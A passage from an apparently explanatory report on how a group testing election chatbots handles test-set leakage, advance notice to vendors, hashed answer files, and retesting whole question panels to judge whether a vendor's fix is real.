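- the number of alarms, including those that the group didn't confirm
- its funding and any ties to the vendors

Published prompts can leak into training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, says this risk falls substantially only if evaluators withhold a large part of the test set. The group's plan to withhold half of its questions fits that advice, though the post calls the right amount an open question.

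### Telling the vendor first

Telling the vendor about a finding before publication gives it a chance to find mistakes. It may know that the test accounts were part of an experiment, or point to an official notice that the group missed. An objection like Anthropic's to the October voting test, that an API may bypass some safeguards, is also more useful at this stage. But the vendor may quietly fix the chatbot within days and then say that nobody can reproduce the finding.

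The group can deal with both problems by finishing the confirmatory sample before it gives notice. On the day the sample ends, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the file of answers. It then sends the vendor the answers, times, settings and scoring rule, and allows perhaps a week for a reply. If the vendor finds an error, the group can correct the scores without collecting new answers. If the vendor fixes the chatbot, the dated sample still shows how it behaved before the fix. The hash proves only that nobody has edited the file since that day, but the vendor can look up the conversations in its own logs if it doubts they are genuine.

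After the reply, the group repeats the sample. If the failure rate has fallen from 12.4% to 10.4%, the group should publish both figures with their dates. The fall would be good for voters, but its timing alone wouldn't prove that the notice caused it.

The group should judge a fix by retesting the whole panel, not just the questions that failed before. Suppose it asks every question twice in one week and sends the vendor the 27 that failed at least once. Those 27 failed 74% of the time that week. If failure rates follow the beta distribution used earlier, they would fail only about 58% of the time on a retest even if the vendor did nothing, because some had failed by bad luck, and the group could mistake that drop for a fix. Adding reserve questions to the retest shows whether the fix extends beyond the wording the vendor has seen.

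If a chatbot misstates a deadline that is only days away, the group can't wait for a confirmatory sample. It should save the answers and tell the vendor and the state's election office at once. It can then drop the questions about that deadline from the comparison, as it did when the court moved the date.
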